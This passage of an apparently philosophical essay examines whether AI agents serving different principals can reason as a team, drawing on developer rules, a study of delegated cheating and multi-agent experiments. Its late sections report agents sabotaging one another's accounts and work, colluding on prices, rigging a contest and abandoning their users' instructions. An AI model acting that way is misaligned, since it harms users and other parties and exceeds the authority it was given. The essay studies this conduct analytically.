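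A defender of the constraint could say that it concerns only what an agent does now. On this reading, both agents fully comply by not lying to the provider, and tomorrow's messages result from past wrongs. This avoids self-defeat, but it also means that an agent need not treat two more of its own lies going out tomorrow as a reason to act today.

In the packaging case the constraint isn't self-defeating on either reading, because only agent 1 would lie, and it can choose not to. Its principal does slightly worse under the honest plan, but Parfit's revision applies only when agents achieve their aims worse overall, and honesty is one of agent 1's aims. So R1 doesn't require the lie. Regan would compare 10 minus the supplier's loss with 8, and would favour the lie if the supplier lost less than 2. If the bigger discount only moves money from the supplier to the three firms, the supplier loses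 exactly 2 and the plans tie.

### Developers' rules for their models

Askell and colleagues list seven hard constraints that Claude must never break, including rules against helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties and against substantially undermining human oversight of AI. They describe these as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions". The constraints are agent-relative, since they restrict what Claude itself does and don't set goals for it to promote. They admit that this has unattractive results. For example, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent someone else's biological weapons attack. They accept these results because they want Claude to be predictable.

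These filters apply to Claude's own actions, not to joint plans. Refusing never violates them, but the packaging case shows that a late refusal can be worse for everyone than an early one.

Honesty isn't on the list of hard constraints, but Askell and colleagues want it to work almost like one, so Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with. If agent 1 were Claude, it should refuse to invent the rival's offer, even after the others had cancelled.

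The rules for agents 2 and 3 are looser. Claude's honesty principles cover only what Claude itself asserts. Whether it may help someone else deceive depends on the benefits and harms, including how likely and severe the harm is and whether Claude would be its immediate cause. Askell and colleagues generally consider direct harm worse than harm that occurs through another person's free choice. For example, they judge a locksmith who breaks into a house more harshly than one who teaches lockpicking to someone who then breaks in, though they allow that both may have acted wrongly. Claude could therefore have more freedom to cancel an order as agent 2 than to tell the lie as agent 1.

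This is closer to the narrow filter than the wide one. Kutz could object that agent 2 isn't much like the teacher, because it cancels its order specifically to make this lie work. Claude might still refuse to help after weighing the harm to the supplier, but the rule doesn't settle the matter in advance.

Askell and colleagues also distinguish the principals Claude acts for from other people whose interests it should take into account. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. So the supplier can have some protection from the team without being a member of it.

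Claude should treat instructions from other principals' agents as information rather than orders. It may be suspicious of agents that behave badly, even if they are other copies of Claude. But when one copy of Claude directs others as subordinates, the directing copy counts as their principal. Claude also must not collude with other AIs in unsafe behaviour such as escaping human control. That rule is mainly about oversight of AI, so it wouldn't obviously cover a lie about the price of packaging.

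OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses a related danger, that a third party could mislead a model into pursuing the wrong objective, for example with malicious instructions hidden in a website. It requires the model to follow a chain of command that determines which instructions apply. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names the company, developers and users as sources of instructions. It also expects models to control real-world side effects carefully when they fill in unspecified details, as a loyal purchasing agent would need to do if its user had asked only for the lowest price. OpenAI revised the rules in August 2026, but according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the main changes concerned other matters, such as conversations with teenagers and how models handle false premises.

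Principals can't remove every limit on their agents either. Riedl and Desai point out that a principal's authority never overrides the law. If the lie about the rival's offer would be fraud, no firm could authorize agent 1 to tell it. They also note that agency law protects third parties, who may need to know whom an agent represents before deciding whether to do business. They think designers of AI agents have paid too little attention to this.

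### How readily agents cheat when asked

Developers' rules describe how models should behave, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't always succeed. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested what people ask their agents to do and what the agents then do.

In the first two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, people privately saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, and fewer of them chose honesty when their instructions were vaguer, which made it easier to get the machine to cheat without saying so. About 75 per cent chose honesty when they had to specify what the machine should report for each roll, about 50 per cent when they picked example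 data to train it on, and about 15 per cent when they only set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

The firms in the packaging case could do the same. A firm that told agent 1 to "get the best price" might end up deceiving the supplier even though it never asked the agent to lie.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. They didn't clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from humans. In a fourth study, a 35 per cent tax went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from an outsider. Here people asked for slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of income and human agents 85.0 per cent.

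The human and machine agents themselves differed much more. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing. Machine agents carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task.

If agent 1 refused to lie as often as these agents refused to cheat, the average value of the deceptive plan to the three principals would be 10 − 8q.

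| Agent 1 | Chance of refusing | Deceptive plan | Honest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, at the lowest compliance rate | 75% | 4.0 | 8 |
| Human, at the highest compliance rate | 60% | 5.2 | 8 |
| Machine, as in the tax task | 40% | 6.8 | 8 |
| Machine, as in the die-roll task | 5% | 9.6 | 8 |

With a human in agent 1's place, even a team that cared nothing for the supplier would choose the honest plan, because the risk of a refusal is too high. A machine as compliant as those in the die-roll task removes that practical reason for honesty. The table is only an illustration, since the rates could be quite different for a lie to a supplier, and developers have since replaced all the models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3). Köbis and colleagues note that their tasks left out collusion and teams. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues,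 2026) still treats the effect of delegation on honesty and cooperation as an open question.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the machines from cheating. They tested a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting the task is dishonest, and an explicit ban on misreporting. They placed each message either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The explicit ban worked best, especially in the user's request. By analogy, telling agent 1 not to claim offers it doesn't have might work better than telling it to be fair. But somebody would have to foresee that lie, and the firm writing the request is among those that would profit from it.

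Principals may not want such a ban. In another study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

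## Agents of different principals in one market: can they be one team?

The packaging case assumed that agents buying for three different firms could form a team. These agents can share a plan, but team reasoning requires each of them to ask what the group should do, and each was hired to ask what it should do for its own firm.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cara have AI agents from three different developers, and the agents buy computing time in the same market. Each agent has a few hours to spare this week. One of the three principals will run short, but nobody yet knows which, and each is equally likely. The other two agents can then each lend an hour. Each hour lent leaves the lender's principal worse off by 2 and the borrower's better off by 5. The agents will never deal with one another again.

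If both lend, the principal who runs short gains 10 and the other two lose 2 each. So on Monday, before anyone knows who will run short, each principal can expect to gain 2 if all three agents are ready to lend. On Wednesday Ben runs short. Ada now loses 2 if her agent lends, whatever Cara's agent does, and gets nothing back.

A team reasoner asks what the three of them should do, sees that each hour lent raises the total by 3, and lends. A loyal agent asks what is best for Ada and keeps the hour. Both answer correctly, but they are answering different questions. In Gold and Sugden's version of the inference, every member wants team utility maximized, whereas Ada wants her agent to maximize her own benefit. The two aims agree on Monday and conflict on Wednesday. An agent that reasoned as a team member only when the answer benefited Ada would still be reasoning just for her.

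### What the agents would need

Members of a team have to see the same problem. Agents that run on the same model are more likely to, because they tend to think alike. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. But thinking alike doesn't make agents see a problem as "ours". Anthropic also had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. Without another way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

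Agents of different principals also know different things. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups using Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups using other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. These agents had no reason to keep secrets from one another, but Ada's agent often would.

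In a team of the kind Sugden describes, each member also needs assurance that the others will do their part. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) discusses a supervising agent that gives tasks to sub-agents. The supervisor may not know what a sub-agent is like when it delegates, or what the sub-agent does afterwards. It can't see everything the sub-agent has read, can't work out its behaviour from the model's parameters, and may never see its real reasoning. Ada's agent faces the same obstacles with Ben's agent, and also has no authority over it. The remedies the paper takes from economics, such as screening agents and rewarding good results, change an agent's incentives, so they can make Ben's agent reliable without making it a team member.

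Experience can give agents some assurance about one another. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. Mythos 5 chose routes with about 85 per cent accuracy even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Agents that meet only once, as in the computing pool, have no such record.

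The team also needs an objective. Maximizing the total benefit and seeking mutual benefit lead to the same plan when everyone is equally likely to run short, but they can lead to different plans when the chances are unequal, as they did when the stakes were unequal. If Ada had only a 10 per cent chance of running short, she could expect to lose 0.8 by taking part. A team maximizing the total would still include her, while one seeking mutual benefit would have to compensate her or let her stay out.

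In either case, her agent needs authority to join. Current agents may have detailed instructions without this authority. For *Project Deal*, a marketplace Anthropic set up among its staff, Claude first interviewed people about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices and how they wanted their agents to negotiate, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*. Such an interview authorises an agent to strike bargains, but not to accept a worse price because the other person would benefit more.

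Finally, the team needs a rule for leaving. If members may leave whenever they like, Ada's and Cara's agents will both leave on Wednesday when they learn that they would have to lend, and nobody will ever borrow anything. If members may never leave, Ada has to keep lending even after another agent has cheated. A better rule would let agents leave on Monday, or after another member has failed to lend. The rule must bind the principals too, because otherwise Ada could tell her agent on Wednesday not to lend. A human member of a club can ignore such a request from a friend, but people would have other reasons to worry about an AI agent that ignored its principal's instructions.

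### Is there a reason to say "we"?

If the agents had all these things, Ada's agent could reason as a team member, but it might still have no reason to. Schinner (2024), in *The Rationality of Team Reasoning*, calls this the justification problem. "What should I do?" leads to keeping and "What should we do?" leads to lending, but neither question settles which one an agent should ask.

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should tell us whether to think as "I" or "we". She argued that I can recognize, as an individual, that a group I belong to could bring about outcomes I prefer to any I could bring about alone. Gold and Colman doubt that this gives anyone a purely instrumental reason to identify with the group. If I judge the outcomes by my own aims, I have already put my standpoint above the group's. Judging them from a neutral standpoint, as Regan does,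 requires agents who have already adopted moral aims. Gold and Colman also cite the economist Nicholas Bardsley, who points out that when I ask whether to think as "I" or "we", I am already thinking as "I".

Gold and Colman question the argument that the individual's aims come first because individuals do the choosing. Strictly speaking, they reply, a person at a particular moment does the choosing. My present self may want to spend what my future self will need, yet most people think that the aims of the whole person count. Similarly, Ada's agent has reason on Monday to want to lend on Wednesday, provided the others would too, and it may see a lapse on Wednesday as a failure of its own plan. But Monday's agent and Wednesday's agent both work for Ada, so it is easier to justify one giving something up for the other than to justify Ada giving something up for Ben.

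Hired agents differ from the people in this debate in that someone else sets their aims. Ada can decide, based on her own interests, whether her agent should reason alone or as part of a group. So she may have an instrumental reason to want a team-reasoning agent even if the agent itself has no such reason to become one.

As with Kantian agents, whether a principal does better with a team reasoner depends on how well the other agents recognize a pretender. If the others are team reasoners, she can expect to gain 2 with an agent like them, and 3.33 with one that borrows but never lends, unless they exclude it. She does better with the team reasoner if they would recognize the pretender more than 40 per cent of the time.

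#### Identity before principles

In *Unstrapping the Straitjacket of 'Preference'* (2001), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that we can't know which principle of choice is rational for someone until we know who they take themselves to be. If I see myself as an independent agent, it makes sense to maximize my own utility, but if I see myself as a member of a group, I have reason to do my part in what the group has reason to do. She rejects the assumption that we start as individuals and then need a reason to join a group. She was interpreting the economist Amartya Sen, who thought people can rationally act from commitment even when they expect to end up worse off.

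Schinner thinks this leaves the problem unsolved because Anderson doesn't adequately explain why people should identify with humanity, or why this identity should take priority over their other social identities. She also doesn't explain what the "independent agent" is or how it relates to the person who has these identities. Schinner argues that an account by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, whose idea of practical identity Anderson borrowed, can explain the importance of humanity, but only by giving up team reasoning.

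Katharine Browne, in *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018), argues that theories of team reasoning explain what people should do once they reason as a team, but not whether it is rational to become a team reasoner. If we answer that people first identify with the team, we can still ask why they should.

This question is pressing for an AI agent because one sentence in its instructions can give it a new identity. Ada's agent could see itself as her representative, a member of the pool or one of many copies of a model. Anderson is probably right that its reasons depend on which of these it takes itself to be. But Ada made it her representative, so Anderson's view supports lending only if she has made membership of the pool part of that role.

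### Reasoning as a member, or for oneself with the group in view

An agent can want the best for a group without reasoning as a member of it. Raul Hakli, Kaarlo Miller and Raimo Tuomela draw this distinction in *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning* (2010). Someone in the "we-mode" reasons as a member and asks what the group should do. Someone in the "pro-group I-mode" has adopted the group's aim but still asks "What should I do?", given what the others will probably do.

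In the computing pool, both kinds of agent lend, because every hour lent adds 3. Suppose instead that Ben's job needs two extra hours and that one hour alone is useless. The table shows the change in the three principals' total benefit.

| | Cara's agent lends | Cara's agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's agent lends** | 6 | −2 |
| **Ada's agent keeps** | −2 | 0 |

This is the Hi-Lo problem again. Two agents that reason individually about how to maximize this total could both keep their hours, whereas agents that reason as members of a team both lend them. Hakli and colleagues use Bacharach's results to argue that team reasoning is not just a special case of individual reasoning.

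Neither way of reasoning is loyal in the ordinary sense, because both weigh Ben's gain against Ada's loss. A loyal agent can also consider the group, but only as a means to Ada's benefit. It would join the pool on Monday and look for a way out on Wednesday. So an agent that lends may be reasoning in any of these ways, or it may just fear a penalty.

### Three answers

#### Yes, if the principals authorise it

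Ada may want her agent to join a team. If the pool looks good to her on Monday, she can tell her agent to work out what is best for all three principals this week and do its part. The agent then considers Ben's interests because Ada told it to. Similarly, when a club releases a footballer to play for his country, he passes to teammates from rival clubs whenever this helps the national team, and his club doesn't object.

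Authorisation changes how Ada's agent reasons only if it gives the agent some discretion. If her instruction to lend covers the case, the agent is only obeying it. But suppose Ben runs short of storage, and the instruction mentions only computing time. An agent that reasons as a member of the team would see that lending storage does the same good, while one that only follows the instruction would do nothing. This discretion also makes authorisation risky for Ada, because she can't foresee everything the team might want from her. She could limit the risk by capping what her agent may give up, for example at 2 in any week.

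#### Only as bargaining that looks like teamwork

The principals could get the same benefits from a contract. In the running dilemma, a large enough penalty would make a loyal agent lend even if it did not care about Ben. Sugden's own account has moved in this direction. In it, team members now ask what agreement it would be rational for each of them to make if everyone could be sure that all would keep it.

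People sometimes seem to cooperate on the terms they would have agreed to if they could have talked. Psychologists call this virtual bargaining. Gold and Colman object that an imaginary bargain gives nobody a rational reason to expect the others to keep it. The objection matters less for AI agents, because they can often negotiate a real bargain in seconds.

This answer has a weakness, because it depends on somebody being able to check what the agents say. If Ada's agent could safely make the false claim that it had no hours to spare, an agent that was only bargaining would keep the hour, unless it had a separate commitment to honesty, while an agent reasoning as a member of the team would lend it.

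#### No, because it divides loyalty

On Wednesday, a team reasoner acting for Ada weighs her loss of 2 against Ben's gain of 5 and decides against her. If a lawyer gave up part of a client's claim because the money would do the other side more good, the client would be right to feel betrayed, even if the lawyer had calculated correctly. Ada has reason to doubt her agent's advice if the team can ask its members for sacrifices, but a team that can never do so adds little to a contract.

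Ada agreed to this on Monday, but her consent counts only if somebody had told her the odds. She may not have understood how often her agent would decide against her. If her chance of running short was really 10 per cent instead of a third, the arrangement was bad for her from the start.

#### Lawyers who settle

Opposing lawyers settle most of their disputes, so they are a good test of these answers. Suppose a client claims 100, both lawyers think she has an even chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side 15. She can expect 35 from a trial, and the other side can expect to lose 65. Any settlement between those amounts is better for both clients. Each lawyer can recommend 50 purely out of loyalty to their own client, so this is bargaining, however friendly the negotiations are.

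The lawyers have a harder problem before they settle, because each could help their own client by hiding documents or wasting the other side's time. If both do this, both clients end up worse off. Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argue in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) that clients can escape this dilemma by choosing lawyers with a reputation for cooperating, who would lose that reputation if they obstructed. The developers of AI agents could have a similar reason to make agents that cooperate reliably, but this doesn't require the agents to reason as a team.

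Collaborative law comes closer to making the two sides one team. The clients and their lawyers sign an agreement to settle out of court, and both lawyers must withdraw if the talks fail. In 2007 the ethics committee of the Colorado Bar Association decided that a lawyer who signed such an agreement with the other side had a conflict of interest that the client couldn't waive. Later that year the American Bar Association's ethics committee disagreed and allowed such agreements if the client gives informed consent. Under these agreements, each lawyer still advises only their own client.

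The bargaining answer therefore seems right for most of what hired agents do. An authorised team is also coherent, but the principal must have set membership as a task, with limits and an end. Ada's agent can then be loyal to the policy she chose, though not to her interests at every moment. If it joined without her permission, it would be disloyal.

### Which "we" do language models see?

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) suggests that a group label is enough to change how language models treat one another. The researchers gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, drawn from nine sets of tasks. Each model also saw the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. Without group labels, models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model which group it belonged to,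 and labels showing its peers' group.

| Basis of the groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colours | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The increase from 13.3 per cent for a model's own family and the decrease for human peers could easily be chance. The other differences are statistically significant, and the largest came from a meaningless division into blue and green. People showed much bigger effects in a similar experiment in 1990, conforming with their own group 58 per cent of the time and with the other group 8 per cent of the time.

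When the models reasoned before answering, they followed unlabelled peers only 6.7 per cent of the time. On average, they followed peers labelled as their own group 8.1 per cent of the time and peers labelled as the other group 5.6 per cent of the time. Neither rate differed significantly from the rate for unlabelled peers, so agents that reason at length may be less susceptible to labels.

Bacharach thought that group identification comes before team reasoning, and these results may show a faint version of that identification. They don't show team reasoning, because each model answered alone, with no joint plan to choose and no team to benefit. Copying wrong answers also wouldn't have helped a team that wanted correct ones. In a market, this tendency could hurt principals. Ada's agent might believe a false claim about a product more readily because the seller's agent said that the two agents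 came from the same developer.

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested groups that did have a common aim. Each group had 9 to 25 agents from up to five open-weight model families. In one game the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes, and in another they had to vote members out one by one. In each round every agent voted and sent a message to two others. The group succeeded or failed together, so no agent could gain by favouring its own family.

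The researchers ran each version 50 times. When the agents saw labels for one another's model family, whether true or shuffled, they split into factions that tended to agree among themselves. This happened in all 24 experiments with family labels and in none of the 12 without labels. When the labels were false, the factions mostly followed the labels rather than the real models. Colours had the same effect. On average, groups with true labels took 30 per cent more rounds and generated 55 per cent more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent.

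So a common objective wasn't enough to make the agents act as one group. The labels led them to form factions that had nothing to do with the task. But these factions needn't have been teams in Bacharach's sense. An agent could produce the same pattern by giving more weight to votes from its own family, without reasoning about what its faction should do. The models were also fairly small, and Del Giudice and colleagues didn't test the closed models that many commercial agents use.

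They recommend hiding the labels from the agents and letting a coordinating system keep them for auditing. A company that runs all the agents can do this easily. An open market may have nobody in that position, and agents there need some information about one another to be confident that the others will cooperate. The false labels suggest that a developer's name is poor evidence anyway. A record of whether an agent has kept its agreements would be more useful.

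### Agents with conflicting instructions

Agents cooperate fairly well when they all work for one principal. Anthropic asked 45 agents to search 15 software projects for security flaws and gave them a forum to coordinate on. They specialized, built their own tools and found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, but they used about a quarter as many tokens and searched fewer parts of the code. In the parts that both groups searched, they were about equally efficient.

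Conflicting instructions represent different principals better, and copies of the same model didn't act as a team when Anthropic gave them such instructions. The company put three copies to work on the same piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

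How the conflicts ended depended on the model. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the conflict didn't end. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although it and another Mythos model often locked rivals out first. In many of the peaceful endings, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. A loyal agent could do the same once it saw that fighting was getting its user nowhere, so these endings don't show that the agents were acting as a team. Asking a human also returns the decision to someone who may have the authority to make it.

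In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 instead agreed to hold a contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, as a shrewd bargainer would. When Rust won, the other two agents accepted the result and gave up their users' instructions. That is harder to explain as loyalty, since the contest wasn't binding. They may have been keeping an agreement, or reasoning as members of a group that needed a single winner. Either way, their users hadn't authorised them to stake the task on a contest. Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), considers it an important question how readily agents will abandon their own task for one that a group assigns.

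Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product, each aiming to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Like other pricing agents, they may have done this out of loyalty to their own principals rather than through team reasoning. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another acted alike but did not choose the action that was best for them all. They adopted the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

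*Project Deal* is the closest of these experiments to an ordinary market. For one week, agents traded on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that no human took part at any step. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, one agent expressed delight that some items were going to "a fellow Claude".

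The prices suggest that the agents were still bargaining against each other. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that sellers using the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more per item than those using Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average deal, which was about $22. A team that added up its members' benefits would have no reason to push for the extra $2.68, because the price only moves money between buyer and seller. The people with weaker agents didn't clearly notice that they were doing worse. All the agents were Claude models and all the principals were colleagues, so agents from several developers, acting for strangers, would probably be less friendly.

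No agents in these experiments had their principals' permission to act as a team. The computing pool could be used to test agents that do. Some principals would give permission and others would not, and every agent would sometimes be able to withhold an hour undetected. Agents that lent only when others could check would be bargaining. If agents lent even when no one could check, but only with permission, that would be much better evidence that an agent can belong to a team and still be loyal.
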